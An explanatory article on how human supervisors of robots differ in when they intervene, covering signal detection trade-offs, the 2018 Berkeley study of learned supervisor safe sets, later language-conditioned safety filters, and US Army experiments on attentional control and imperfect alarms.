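# How Robot Supervisors Differ in Their Safety Concerns, and What This Means for Design

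## What a robot supervisor does, and how supervisors can differ

In supervisory control, a person gives a machine a goal, watches it act, and steps in when something looks wrong. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do operators of power plants and fleets of delivery robots. Someone who reads along while a software agent fills in a web form or edits code does much the same job.

Two people supervising the same robot may step in at different moments, with one stopping it when the other would have let it run. Designers usually build one robot for both of them. They therefore need to know whether such differences are large and stable enough to design for, and whether a robot fitted to its supervisor would do better than one with a single sensible setting for everybody.

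### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describe a manager who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. In the strict sense of the term, the computer senses the results of its actions and adjusts to them without human intervention. In a looser sense, it may only translate a person's commands into detailed actions or condense data for display. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

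Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments continuously, but intervenes and gives new instructions less often. Learning feeds back into planning even more slowly.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes two control loops. One connects the person to the robot through an interface, and the other connects the robot to the world through its sensors and motors. The second loop keeps running when the person isn't attending to the robot. A person with several robots can attend to only one at a time, so it matters how long a robot can go without attention before its expected performance falls below an acceptable level (its "neglect time"), and how long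 the person needs to understand a robot's situation, choose a command and give it.

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes what the system is doing, such as correcting its path, pausing it or taking the controls. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the automation carries on. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car sees a group of preschoolers approaching and holds the car until they have passed. The car then carries on parking, whereas an emergency stop would have shut it down, and the intervention does not change how it parks in future.

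*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a gradual process in which the supervisor notices and interprets cues, and evidence builds up until it warrants an intervention. A supervisor's intervention threshold is the level of perceived danger at which they step in.

### Two errors and one threshold

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. A needless intervention is one where the system would have handled the case safely on its own. Some robotics papers, including *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018), call this a false positive. A missed failure is a case that needed an intervention but did not get one in time.

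Missed failures are the obvious danger, but needless interventions delay the work and take attention that another robot may need. An operator who corrects a system too often or too forcefully can also make it unstable. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, people leave a system alone too long because it has always done well, because they cannot cope and want to avoid responsibility, or because they forget. They say people interfere too much because the system has failed before, because they do not know what it will do if left alone, or because they like to be involved.

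Needless interventions are hard to count because nobody sees what the robot would have done if the supervisor had not stopped it. An experimenter with a simulator can rerun the case without the intervention, but the owner of a real robot usually cannot.

Psychologists analyse this kind of decision with signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* briefly introduces. An observer receives evidence that tends to be stronger when a signal is present than when there is only noise, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a criterion and responds whenever the evidence exceeds it. For a robot supervisor, the evidence is how dangerous the situation looks, and the criterion is the intervention threshold. Some safe situations look more dangerous than some dangerous ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

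To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose perceived danger averages 0 in safe cases and 2 in dangerous ones, with a bell-shaped spread (standard deviation 1) around each average.

| Intervention threshold | Safe cases interrupted | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

Raising the threshold leads to fewer needless interventions but more missed failures. Lowering it does the reverse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a checker catches every error by rejecting everything. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the supervisor needs a clearer view. If a better camera moved the average for dangerous cases from 2 to 3, a supervisor with a threshold of 1.5 would intervene needlessly in 7% of safe cases and miss 7% of dangerous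 ones.

The best threshold in the table depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check other systems' work, treats the choice as a sum of the error rates, each weighted by the seriousness of that error. The choice also depends on how rare danger is. If 10 approaches in 1,000 are dangerous, a supervisor with a threshold of 1 catches about 8 of them and interrupts about 157 safe ones. About 95% of that supervisor's interventions are then needless, but the threshold may still be sensible, given how bad a crash is.

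### Two supervisors and a wall

A delivery robot must drive around a wall that blocks its route. It can turn safely as late as 1.5 m from the wall, but its designers have set it to turn at 2 m and keep that distance as it goes around. Supervisor A intervenes if the robot comes within 1.8 m of the wall, and supervisor B intervenes if it comes within 3 m. A never intervenes, because the robot has always turned by then. B intervenes every time, which is unnecessary as long as the robot is working properly.

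Stepping in earlier does give B a larger safety margin. If a fault keeps the robot from turning at 2 m, B steps in 1.5 m before the last safe turning point, while A steps in only 0.3 m before it. At 1 m per second, A has less than a third of a second to spare, so a glance away is enough to cause a missed failure.

The designers could have the robot turn at 3.2 m. Neither supervisor would interrupt, but every trip would be longer, including those A watches. Going 1.2 m farther out and 1.2 m back adds 2.4 m, or 2.4 seconds at the same speed. If each of B's interruptions delays the robot by 20 seconds, the wide turn saves time overall only when B watches more than about 12% of the trips. Setting the turn according to who is on duty would avoid the detour when A is watching, but someone would first have to find out what each supervisor wants.

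All this assumes that B's 3 m is something to accommodate. Whether it is depends on where it comes from.

### Five reasons for B's three metres

A may worry that the robot will hit the wall, while B worries that a child will run out from behind the wall. In another version of Herrmann's parking example, the driver takes over the parking to keep the car off the unprotected ground around a tree. The car's software may not account for damage to that ground. An evaluator would count such an intervention as needless only if their definition of "safe" left out the supervisor's concern. Explaining the robot's steering to B will not help, so the designers would have to give the robot a way to detect people near the corner or show B that nobody can get there.

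A second possibility is that B has a wrong mental model of how the robot moves, senses and decides. For example, B may believe that the robot needs 2.8 m to turn. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that an operator's mental model can differ significantly from the real system, and that the designer's may not match it completely either. They suggest asking operators how likely each response of the system is and comparing the answers with what happens. If B confidently predicts a crash at 2.5 m, B is mistaken, and either training or a line on the screen showing the planned turn could correct the mistake. B is unlikely to discover it unaided, because someone who always stops the robot at 3 m never sees it turn at 2 m.

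Or B may understand the robot well and want more room. The safety margin is the extra distance or time a supervisor wants beyond what the system needs, and here A's is 0.3 m and B's is 1.5 m. B has no mistaken belief for training to correct. The designers can grant the wish, refuse it or try to persuade B to accept less, but any of these means deciding whose preference counts and who bears the consequences. In *Automation*, a short note on the future of the field, Sheridan calls for measuring costs and benefits in terms of individual values as well as money, and a wish for more margin is a good case for doing so. The wish need not be a fixed trait. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators with identical training can still differ in how they weigh speed against accuracy, and that balance shifts with the payoffs they perceive, which peers and management policy can influence. For example,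 a supervisor whose employer docks pay for scratched paint has a reason to want a larger margin.

Differences in ability and attention can produce the same intervention distance. Suppose B needs 1.5 seconds to press the right button after deciding to act. If the robot moves at 1 m per second, an intervention that B begins at 3 m takes effect at 1.5 m, so 3 m leaves B no margin. Watching several robots has a similar effect, because B may not get to look at this one again before it reaches the wall. But a heavy workload can also cause B to miss failures. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* distinguishes sensitivity, how well an observer tells signal from noise, from bias, where the observer sets the criterion for reporting a signal. Poor sensitivity worsens the trade-off between missed failures and unnecessary interventions, and moving the criterion only reduces one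 error by increasing the other. Giving B fewer robots to watch or a well-timed alarm might help more.

Supervisors also differ in experience. Somebody who saw a robot hit a wall last week will watch the next one closely, and a newcomer may distrust any machine. Experience mostly works through the other four sources, since it changes what people fear, corrects or distorts their mental models, alters the margin they want and builds skill. It still deserves separate treatment because it keeps accumulating, so a turning distance that suits B in the first week may be wrong by the tenth.

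A log of interventions would show 3 m in every one of these cases. The disguise can be nearly complete, as signal detection theory makes plain. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which the best criterion depends on how common the targets are, on the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and on how similar targets and non-targets look. For the bell curves used above, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

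threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) / (p × r)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the chance that a case is dangerous, and r is how many times worse a missed failure is than a needless intervention. A supervisor who puts p at 1 in 100 and r at 100 should step in at about 1.0. Another who agrees about p but considers a crash 1,000 times as bad as an interruption should step in at −0.16. A third keeps r at 100 but believes that 1 case in 10 is dangerous, and should step in at −0.20. The two cautious supervisors both interrupt more than half of all safe cases, and their behaviour is almost impossible to tell apart. Yet if danger really comes up once in 100 approaches, the person who overrates its frequency has made a mistake that evidence could correct, and the person who dreads crashes has made none. Telling them apart takes questions or an experiment.

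### The same person on another day

People also vary from one moment to the next. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes the standard signal detection model, in which the same stimulus can produce a different internal response each time. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* makes a similar assumption about robot supervisors. In its model, a supervisor's interventions are scattered around the edge of their safe set, the states from which they think the system can still avoid danger.

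Scatter of this kind can look like a difference between people. If two supervisors have the same average threshold, with the same standard deviation of 0.3 m around it, and each steps in once, the two distances will differ by 34 cm on average. An observer could easily conclude that one supervisor is bold and the other careful. If each steps in nine times, their averages will typically differ by only about 11 cm. Showing that supervisors differ therefore requires repeated observations of the same people, preferably on different days, as does any statistical method for fitting a system to an individual.

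The robot's own behaviour may also shift the threshold. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) observes that earlier work on learning from corrections used either one threshold for everyone or a separate one for each user or task, and did not consider this effect. If the robot starts to jerk on its approach, A may step in at 2.5 m without having become more cautious in general.

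Random variation also changes the calculation for the wall. If the distances at which A and B interrupt both vary by 0.3 m, A will interrupt the 2 m turn on about a quarter of trips, and B will interrupt the 3.2 m turn just as often. The robot would have to turn at 3.6 m for B to interrupt only about one trip in forty.

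## The Berkeley study of where supervisors think danger begins

Supervisor B's 3 m might come from a false belief about how the robot turns, or from a wish for more room. In 2018 David McPherson, Dexter Scobee and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to infer where people think danger begins from where they step in. They then had simulated robots turn where each supervisor expected them to. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* presents a model of the supervisor, a way of fitting it to one person, and an experiment with 12 people.

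### Safe sets

The robots in the study are simulated cars that drive at a constant speed of 3 and can change heading at a rate of up to 1. Their tightest turn therefore has a radius of 3, the speed divided by the turning rate. Because they cannot brake, they can avoid an obstacle only by turning in time.

Engineers use reachability analysis to work out whether a robot still has time to avoid a disaster. They first mark the states that count as a disaster, here any position inside the obstacle. They then work backwards to find every state from which the car might hit the obstacle even with the best possible steering. A state includes the heading as well as the position, so a car close to an obstacle may be unable to avoid it when facing it but safe when facing away. The analysis assumes that disturbances such as wind push the car towards the obstacle as hard as the assumed limits allow. The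 safe set consists of the states from which the car can always avoid the obstacle despite these disturbances, provided it steers well.

The value function V assigns a number to each state. In its simplest form, V is the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle's edge over the rest of the trip, if the robot steers to keep that distance as large as possible and the disturbance reduces it as much as possible. A value of 0.5 means the robot can still stay at least half a unit from the obstacle. A negative value means a collision may be unavoidable. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more.

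For a car that drives straight at the middle of a round obstacle, with no disturbance, geometry gives a short formula:

V = √(d² + r²) − r − R

Here d is the distance from the car to the obstacle's centre, r is the radius of the car's tightest turn and R is the radius of the obstacle. With r = 3 and R = 1, V falls to zero at d = 2.65, or 1.65 from the obstacle's edge, which is the last point at which the car can start turning and still avoid the obstacle.

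A "minimally invasive" controller lets the robot follow any path inside the safe set and takes over the steering only at the boundary.

### The supervisor's own safe set

In the Berkeley model, a supervisor is a controller of this kind with some human features added. For example, supervisors judge safety from their own mental model of how the robot moves, so their value function, V_S, may differ from V. Someone who believes the car's top turning rate is 0.75 instead of 1 expects a turning radius of 4 instead of 3. By the formula above, their V_S reaches zero at d = 3, and they step in 2 units from the edge when 1.65 would be enough.

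Supervisors may also want a margin, μ, in which case they step in when V_S falls to μ rather than to zero. The level at which they step in varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ, which accounts for misjudged distances and uneven reaction times.

The team borrowed the idea of an internal model from cognitive science research, which suggests that people predict how objects will move by running a noisy simulation in their heads. They wanted to use the idea to build better human-robot teams, not to prove that supervisors run such simulations.

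The idealised supervisor is always cautious enough to step in before the robot leaves the true safe set. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it rules out missed failures and excludes anyone who overestimates the robot's agility.

Under this model, if the robots turn at the edge of the supervisor's safe set rather than the true one, a robot that has detected an obstacle will never cross that edge. If the supervisor sees a robot cross it, that robot has not detected the obstacle, and the supervisor is right to step in. This eliminates needless interventions, provided the supervisor's responses contain no noise and the designers know exactly where the edge is.

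### From interventions to a safe set

To find the line, the Berkeley team start with one candidate value function and calculate V at each point where the person stepped in. If five interventions give values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8, the most likely μ is their mean, 1.0. The most likely variance is the average squared distance from that mean, 0.036, so σ is about 0.19.

A robot that turns at a value of 1.0 will still alarm this person about half the time, because about half of their interventions come earlier than that. If the noise follows a bell curve, a robot that turns sooner, at μ + 2σ (here about 1.38), will turn before reaching more than 97% of the person's intervention points.

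This leaves the question of which value function to use, since the person's beliefs about the robot are unknown. The team computed a library of value functions in advance, one for each of a range of turning rates between 0 and 3, and picked the one that made the person's interventions most likely. With the best μ and σ filled in, the likelihood of p interventions is

(2πσ²)^(−p/2) × e^(−p/2)

which depends on nothing except σ and the number of points. So the winning turning rate is the one that gives the person's intervention points the most nearly equal values. Say the same five points have values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 when the assumed turning rate is 0.75. Then σ is 0.063, a third of what it was, and the likelihood is 3⁵ = 243 times as high. The method would attribute to this person a belief in a sluggish car and a margin of 0.8. For one participant whose data the paper plots, the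 best fit was indeed 0.75.

Comparing spreads like this is biased towards models of sluggish cars, because their value functions are flatter. With an obstacle of radius 1, head-on interventions at d = 3 and d = 4 have values of 0.24 and 1.00 under the true turning radius of 3, a difference of 0.76. Under a radius of 4, the values are 0 and 0.66, a difference of only 0.66. The sluggish model has a smaller spread, although nothing in the person's behaviour favours it. At the extreme, a car that cannot turn at all has the same value on every head-on approach, wherever the person intervenes, so σ is zero. Interventions from other angles add spread to a model that fits them badly, so this bias may not decide the outcome, but it makes the fitted turning rate an unreliable measure of what somebody believes.

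### The experiment

In the first phase, participants drove a robot with the keyboard for one minute to learn how it moved. In the second phase, they watched a robot drive towards an obstacle and decided where to step in. McPherson's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, likens this to a game of chicken in which the software records where people flinch. The second phase produced 440 interventions, an average of 40 for each of the 11 people in the analysis.

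In the third phase, participants supervised teams of robots making trips back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. A robot detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time, and otherwise drove straight into it. Participants could judge which would happen only from the robot's motion. They could click on an obstacle to remove it, but a new one then appeared somewhere else.

Players earned points for each completed trip, lost the same number for each crash, and lost half that number for each obstacle they removed. Removing an obstacle was therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the robot had failed to detect it was above one half. That chance was one in five at the start of an approach, so a player who could infer nothing from the robots' motion should have left every obstacle alone. As a robot got closer without turning, the case for removing the obstacle grew stronger, and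 how quickly it grew depended on when the player thought the robot should have turned.

Each participant supervised three kinds of team:

- The standard team turned at the edge of the true safe set.
- The learned team turned at the edge of the safe set fitted to that participant, at the level μ.
- The conservative team used the true model of the car but treated each obstacle as twice its real size. If that means twice the radius, then in the head-on example above the turn begins 3 units from the obstacle's edge, up from 1.65.

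Each participant compared every pair of teams and filled in a questionnaire after each pair. The order of the comparisons and the obstacle layouts were balanced across participants.

The team recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29, and 11 of them appear in the results. The team had decided to exclude anyone whose fitted danger zone did not cover all of the true one, which is probably why the twelfth is missing.

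### Fewer needless interventions

A needless intervention here means removing an obstacle that every nearby robot had detected and would have avoided.

| Team | Needless interventions per trial | Share of standard | Share the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The choice of team significantly affected the number of needless interventions (F(2,20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). Both the learned team (p = 0.0328) and the conservative team (p < 0.01) led to significantly fewer than the standard team. The conservative team's average was 36% below the learned team's, but with 11 people that difference was not statistically significant.

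The predictions in the last column come from the second phase. Of the 440 points where people had stepped in, 397 lay inside the standard safe set, where a standard robot would still have been driving straight ahead, and 115 lay inside the conservative safe set. For the learned team, the expected number is half, or 220, because its robots turn at each person's average level. Dividing 220 and 115 by 397 gives the predicted shares.

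The predictions come close, which is encouraging because people did rather different things in the two phases. Clicking away an obstacle works up to the moment of impact, whereas steering has to begin earlier. Yet the close match is weak evidence for the fitted mental models, because the prediction for the conservative team uses no personal model, and the one for the learned team would be half of 440 whatever turning rates the method had picked. The match does support the idea that people carried their sense of danger from one task to the next within a single session.

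In the remaining 43 interventions, about one in ten, people stepped in after the robot had left the true safe set, when even the best steering could no longer guarantee avoiding a crash. The idealised supervisor never intervenes this late. The paper does not compare crashes between the teams, so it is unclear whether robots that turned earlier also helped people catch real failures.

### Three kinds of supervisor?

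The paper mentions almost in passing the result that matters most to anyone designing for different supervisors. When the team overlaid the 11 fitted safe sets on the two fixed ones, three resembled the standard set and three the conservative set. The other five shared a different shape, with long, gentle arcs that began early.

These differences probably reflect more than noise. If each person contributed around 40 interventions, a person's average would vary only about a sixth as much as a single intervention. Two people with the same threshold would then rarely produce sets as different as the standard and conservative ones.

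The team identified the three groups by looking at a plot that showed one slice of each set, for robots travelling in one direction. They did not run a clustering algorithm or test whether three groups describe the data better than a smooth range from bold to cautious. With only 11 people, it would have been hard to tell. The 11 sets are compatible with three types, one spectrum, or 11 individuals. McPherson later preferred a more individual reading, writing that "every user has distinct concerns."

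The exclusion rule also cuts off one end of the range by removing people who would let a robot come too close. These supervisors are the most likely to miss a failure. The rule seems to have removed at most one person in twelve, but in a larger study it could remove a whole group of bold supervisors without any sign of it in the results.

It is unclear whether the differences between participants last, because the team measured their thresholds after they had driven the robot for one minute, and nobody came back on another day.

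### False belief or wide margin

According to the paper, the five gentle sets show a preference for gradual, early arcs. But in the model, early and gentle turns come from underestimating how fast the car can turn. As with B's 3 m, it may not be possible to tell from the interventions alone whether the cause is a preference or a mistake about the car.

The formula for head-on approaches shows how complete the confusion can be. Suppose that one supervisor believes the turning radius is 4 and wants no margin. Another knows that it is 3 and wants a margin of 0.24. Faced with an obstacle of radius 1, both step in exactly 2 units from its edge. No number of repetitions will separate them. Other obstacles will, though not by much:

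| Obstacle radius | Distance at which the mistaken supervisor steps in | Distance at which the one who wants a margin steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 2.47 |

A near miss distinguishes the two supervisors better. If the robot is on course to pass 0.1 units to the side of the obstacle, the mistaken supervisor has no reason to intervene, because the robot can drive straight past however badly it turns. The other supervisor intervenes because they want 0.24 units of clearance. Experiments on what people believe should therefore include approaches where the robot's turning ability makes no difference.

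Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, approached the same problem differently. They watched people carry out tasks with known goals, assumed that each action made sense given the person's beliefs about the controls, and searched for the beliefs that best explained the actions. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The fitted beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the software could use them to convert a player's inputs into the actions the player had intended.

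Reddy and colleagues found that several sets of beliefs often explained the same behaviour equally well. With data from just one task, their method could conclude that a player expected every action to lead straight to the goal. They proposed collecting data on several different tasks and favouring beliefs that stay close to the real physics. They also needed to know the goals, because although the method can in principle work without them, the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to find.

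That last condition is a problem for the Berkeley study, because a supervisor's margin is part of what the supervisor wants, and the estimator has to find it at the same time as the believed turning rate. Reddy and colleagues also assumed that beliefs stay fixed, which they considered reasonable for people with some practice, but one minute at the keyboard is hardly enough.

If the aim is only to reduce needless interventions, the reason for a supervisor's expectations doesn't matter with one robot among obstacles of one size. The robot can simply turn where the person expects it to. The reason matters when the obstacles or the robot change. The table above shows the two supervisors differing more as the obstacles grow, and a new robot would have the same effect. If the designers bring in a more agile car and explain its abilities, the supervisor who wants a margin should let it come closer,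 while the other may go on misjudging it.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this warning in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They studied programs that infer safety rules from examples of safe behaviour. In theory and in practice, these programs recover the region from which failure is inevitable, rather than the obstacle itself. This region is larger than the obstacle and, unlike the obstacle, depends on how the robot in the examples moves. Interventions are a different kind of data, but they have the same weakness. A region learned from interventions on one robot reflects both what the person fears and how that robot turns, so designers cannot simply copy it to another robot.

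### Why the learned team did not win

McPherson, Scobee and their colleagues expected people to prefer the learned team to the conservative one because it offered a similar benefit and, for 9 of the 11 participants, its robots took shorter detours. But participants' stated preferences did not differ significantly from indifference (p = 0.8). Trust in the learned team was not clearly higher either, even compared with the standard team (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). A sample this small can easily miss a moderate effect, so a benefit may still exist.

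The researchers explain this result by saying that people judged the robots by how intelligible they were, not by how short their paths were. Robots in both the learned and the conservative team turned early enough for people to tell that they had detected an obstacle, and participants may have cared about little else. The researchers add that some people's learned sets were close to the conservative set, so these participants were comparing two nearly identical teams. They suggest repeating the test with a much more cautious baseline and a task in which efficiency matters more.

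This explanation is plausible, though the team proposed it after seeing the result. It is also in tension with the case for personalisation. If people mostly want to understand what the robot is doing, and a wide berth around every obstacle lets them, then the fitting procedure has given them shorter detours they didn't ask for. How far a cautious setting for everyone can replace personalisation depends on how much the longer detours matter, and in this game they matter little.

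The comparison was also not quite fair to the learned team, because its robots turned at μ, the level at which the model predicts alarm half the time. The researchers had already worked out that turning earlier would help. To match the conservative team's predicted rate of alarm, the learned team's robots would have had to turn at about μ + 0.64σ. They would then have lost some of their advantage in path length, but the paper does not show how much. A better test would give both teams the same rate of needless interventions and compare their detours, or give them the same detours and compare the interventions.

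McPherson later identified a limitation that all three teams share. Each robot drives as if the obstacle weren't there until it reaches a boundary, then swerves. The supervisor learns only at the last possible moment that the robot has detected the obstacle, even if the designers have made that moment earlier.

His alternative is to choose the whole path so that it serves as evidence. Imagine an observer who is deciding between two explanations of what the robot is doing, for example that it has not noticed the obstacle and that it has. Each explanation implies a cost for every path, low for paths that make sense under it and high for those that don't. The robot then takes the path that minimises

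cost if it has noticed − cost if it has not noticed

and so favours movements that would be pointless for a robot unaware of the obstacle. In a simulated example with one destination to the left and one to the right, an ordinary efficient path took three times as long as the informative one to move the same distance towards the correct side. This approach needs an assumption about how observers reason in general, but no record of where a particular supervisor tends to step in. If intelligibility is what people value, it may be a cheaper way of providing it than fitting a safe set to each of them.

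### Learning from stops and from words

Later researchers have kept the idea of a safe set but changed what people must do to define it. In an early follow-up, *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) points out that the Berkeley model predicts when a supervisor will step in to avoid a fixed obstacle, but not which way they will steer or how the rest of the manoeuvre will go. She had eight people steer a simulated vehicle around a moving robot and trained programs to predict their actions. The predictions improved considerably when the programs received reachability values as well as ordinary geometric information. This somewhat supports the view that reachability captures part of how people judge danger, although the group was again very small.

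*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires less from the person, who watches a robot and ends the run when it becomes unsafe. The system compares new states with those where the person stopped earlier runs, and raises a warning that can trigger a backup safety mode. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the warning threshold so that the system catches a chosen share of unsafe states, without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve or that the robot fits a particular family of models. The guarantee covers whatever the person treats as unsafe. If B ends every run at 3 m, the system will learn that limit even though it rests on a mistaken belief.

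People can state their safety concerns in words. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a model trained on images and text turns a person's comments and the robot's camera view into new forbidden regions, and reachability analysis then computes a safe set around them. *From Words to Safety* (2025) does something similar for robots that move around a building, letting a person tell the robot to "move slowly near the crib" or to stay out from under tables. A language model translates the instruction into settings, the robot's perception software locates the crib, and a safety filter (a program that overrides unsafe commands) enforces the rule while the robot moves.

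Spoken rules handle a case that the 2018 model could not. That model used the same obstacles for everybody, so a supervisor who worried about something else would have looked like one who wanted a wide margin or understood steering poorly. With a spoken rule, supervisors can say what worries them, but they convey amounts less well, because "slowly" and "near" leave somebody to choose a speed and a distance, which are what supervisors A and B disagree about. The image-and-text model can also translate a rule wrongly, and the safe set is only as good as the forbidden region it starts from, so *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* lists calibrating that model as future work.

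Some recent user studies examine how a filter should intervene while a person is in control. *Safety with Agency* (2025) put drivers in a realistic racing simulator with a filter that corrects their steering gradually instead of at the last moment. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied than they did with a conventional filter. This fits the preference for gentle arcs in the Berkeley data, although these participants were drivers, not supervisors. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues had people operate a robot arm in virtual reality. Participants felt safer, trusted the system more and noticed less interference when the robot shared control and a filter kept it clear of obstacles than when they did everything themselves. Because the robot's help and the filter were introduced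 together, the comparison cannot show how much of the trust was due to the filter.

Training a separate filter for each supervisor's safety rules would take a lot of work. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single reachability-based filter that takes the rule as text, along with the robot's observations. The evaluation tests whether this filter can match filters trained for one rule each, follow several rules at once, and handle rules it has not met in training. It also tests whether the filter enforces only the stated rule, without becoming cautious about everything else. With such a filter, B could ask for extra room at corners where children play, while A's robot kept turning at 2 m.

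## The US Army experiments on ability, attention and multi-robot control

Participants in the Berkeley study only had to watch robots, but a soldier who operates robots is likely to have other duties at the same time. Some people divide their attention or keep track of several viewpoints better than others. Between 2008 and 2013, the US Army Research Laboratory published a series of experiments on how such differences affect people who work with robots and imperfect software aids. The interfaces are well over a decade old, so the detection rates are a poor guide to what an operator would achieve today. The experiments are more useful for examining whether an aid that suits one group of people harms another.

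### Two simulated jobs

Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and their colleagues used two kinds of simulated job. In one, the participant is the gunner of an armoured vehicle and also looks after one ground robot. The gunner searches for enemies both around the vehicle and through the robot's camera, and answers a spoken question every 33 seconds to simulate talking with the rest of the crew.

In the other job, the participant supervises several robots with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that turns the operator's intentions into detailed commands for the robots. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) describe in *RoboLeader* how the agent changes a route. When a report of a hostile or blocked area arrives, RoboLeader finds the robots whose planned routes pass through it. For each one, it picks a point before the area and another beyond it, computes a path between them that stays close to the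 area's edge, and joins this path to the rest of the original route. The operator then approves or changes the new route. In an experiment with 30 people, RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13% and had no significant effect on how many targets people found.

The researchers measured spatial ability in two main ways. The cube comparison test gives people three minutes to judge whether the cubes in each of 21 pairs, seen from different angles, are the same. The spatial orientation test has 32 questions that require people to imagine themselves facing another way. In the experiment on levels of autonomy described below, the orientation score was the average response time divided by the number of correct answers, so a lower score was better. Someone who took 8 seconds per question and got all 32 right would score the same as someone who took 4 seconds and got 16 right.

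Attentional control is the ability to choose what to attend to and what to ignore. The researchers measured it with a 21-item questionnaire that asks how often statements such as "It is easy for me to alternate between two different tasks" apply. They also asked participants about video games, and classed them as frequent action gamers if they played at least weekly and mostly chose games that demand quick reactions. They split the participants at the median into high and low groups for the test and questionnaire scores.

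### Alarms that cry wolf and alarms that miss

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, gave 24 students the gunner's job and an aid that signalled enemies. With each signal, an icon appeared on the screen and one of eight vibrating devices around the gunner's waist buzzed on the corresponding side. Each drive took about 15 minutes and passed ten enemies and ten civilians. The gunner also had to report the civilians, whom the aid never signalled.

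Twelve students had an aid prone to false alarms, which signalled all ten enemies but also gave eight alarms when nobody was there. The other twelve had an aid prone to misses, which gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten enemies. By the researchers' count, both aids were right 60% of the time.

Earlier research on alarms distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms should make people comply less, while misses should make them rely less and look for enemies themselves, which leaves less attention for other work.

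The effect of the type of aid depended on the students' attentional control, and this interaction was statistically significant (F(1,16) = 7.358, p < 0.05). Averaged over three drives with different robot tasks, students with low attentional control found 73% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 50% with the miss-prone one. Those with high attentional control found 60% and 62%.

Chen and Terrence suggest that people with low attentional control struggled to do several things at once, so they relied on the aid. That worked well when the aid signalled every enemy but badly when it signalled only two in ten. These students found half the enemies with the miss-prone aid, so they cannot have relied on it completely. But their detection rate with it fell from 60% when they only watched the robot's video to 40% when they had to steer the robot, a more demanding task, while students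 with high attentional control found 62% and 64%. With only 12 people using this aid, the difference between the two groups' trends was not significant.

According to this explanation, people with high attentional control trusted their own ability to handle several tasks at once. They looked for enemies themselves when the aid missed them, but also ignored many alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, even though following every alarm would have led them to all ten enemies. The explanation is plausible, but Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence or record where people looked, and the two groups reported similar trust in the aid.

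The conclusion about people with high attentional control, that false alarms hurt them more than misses, is hard to see in averages of 60% and 62%. Part of the reason is that the two aids went to rather different people. Most of the high-attention students with the false-alarm-prone aid also had high spatial ability, which helps people find targets, while most of those with the miss-prone aid had low spatial ability. Separating the students by both traits gives the following detection rates, with the number of people in brackets:

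| Attentional control | Spatial ability | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 66% (4) | 48% (2) |
| Low | High | 100% (1) | 50% (5) |
| High | Low | 38% (2) | 57% (4) |
| High | High | 69% (5) | 83% (1) |

In a like-for-like comparison, students with high attentional control did worse with false alarms, but the 38% comes from two people and the 83% from one. The evidence that misses harmed people with low attentional control is somewhat stronger, because seven students with the miss-prone aid had low attentional control and did poorly whatever their spatial ability.

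The same crossover appeared in how many targets people found with the robot (F(1,16) = 4.801, p < 0.05). Chen and Terrence report another significant interaction for civilians (F(1,16) = 3.602, p < 0.05), but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.08, which does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

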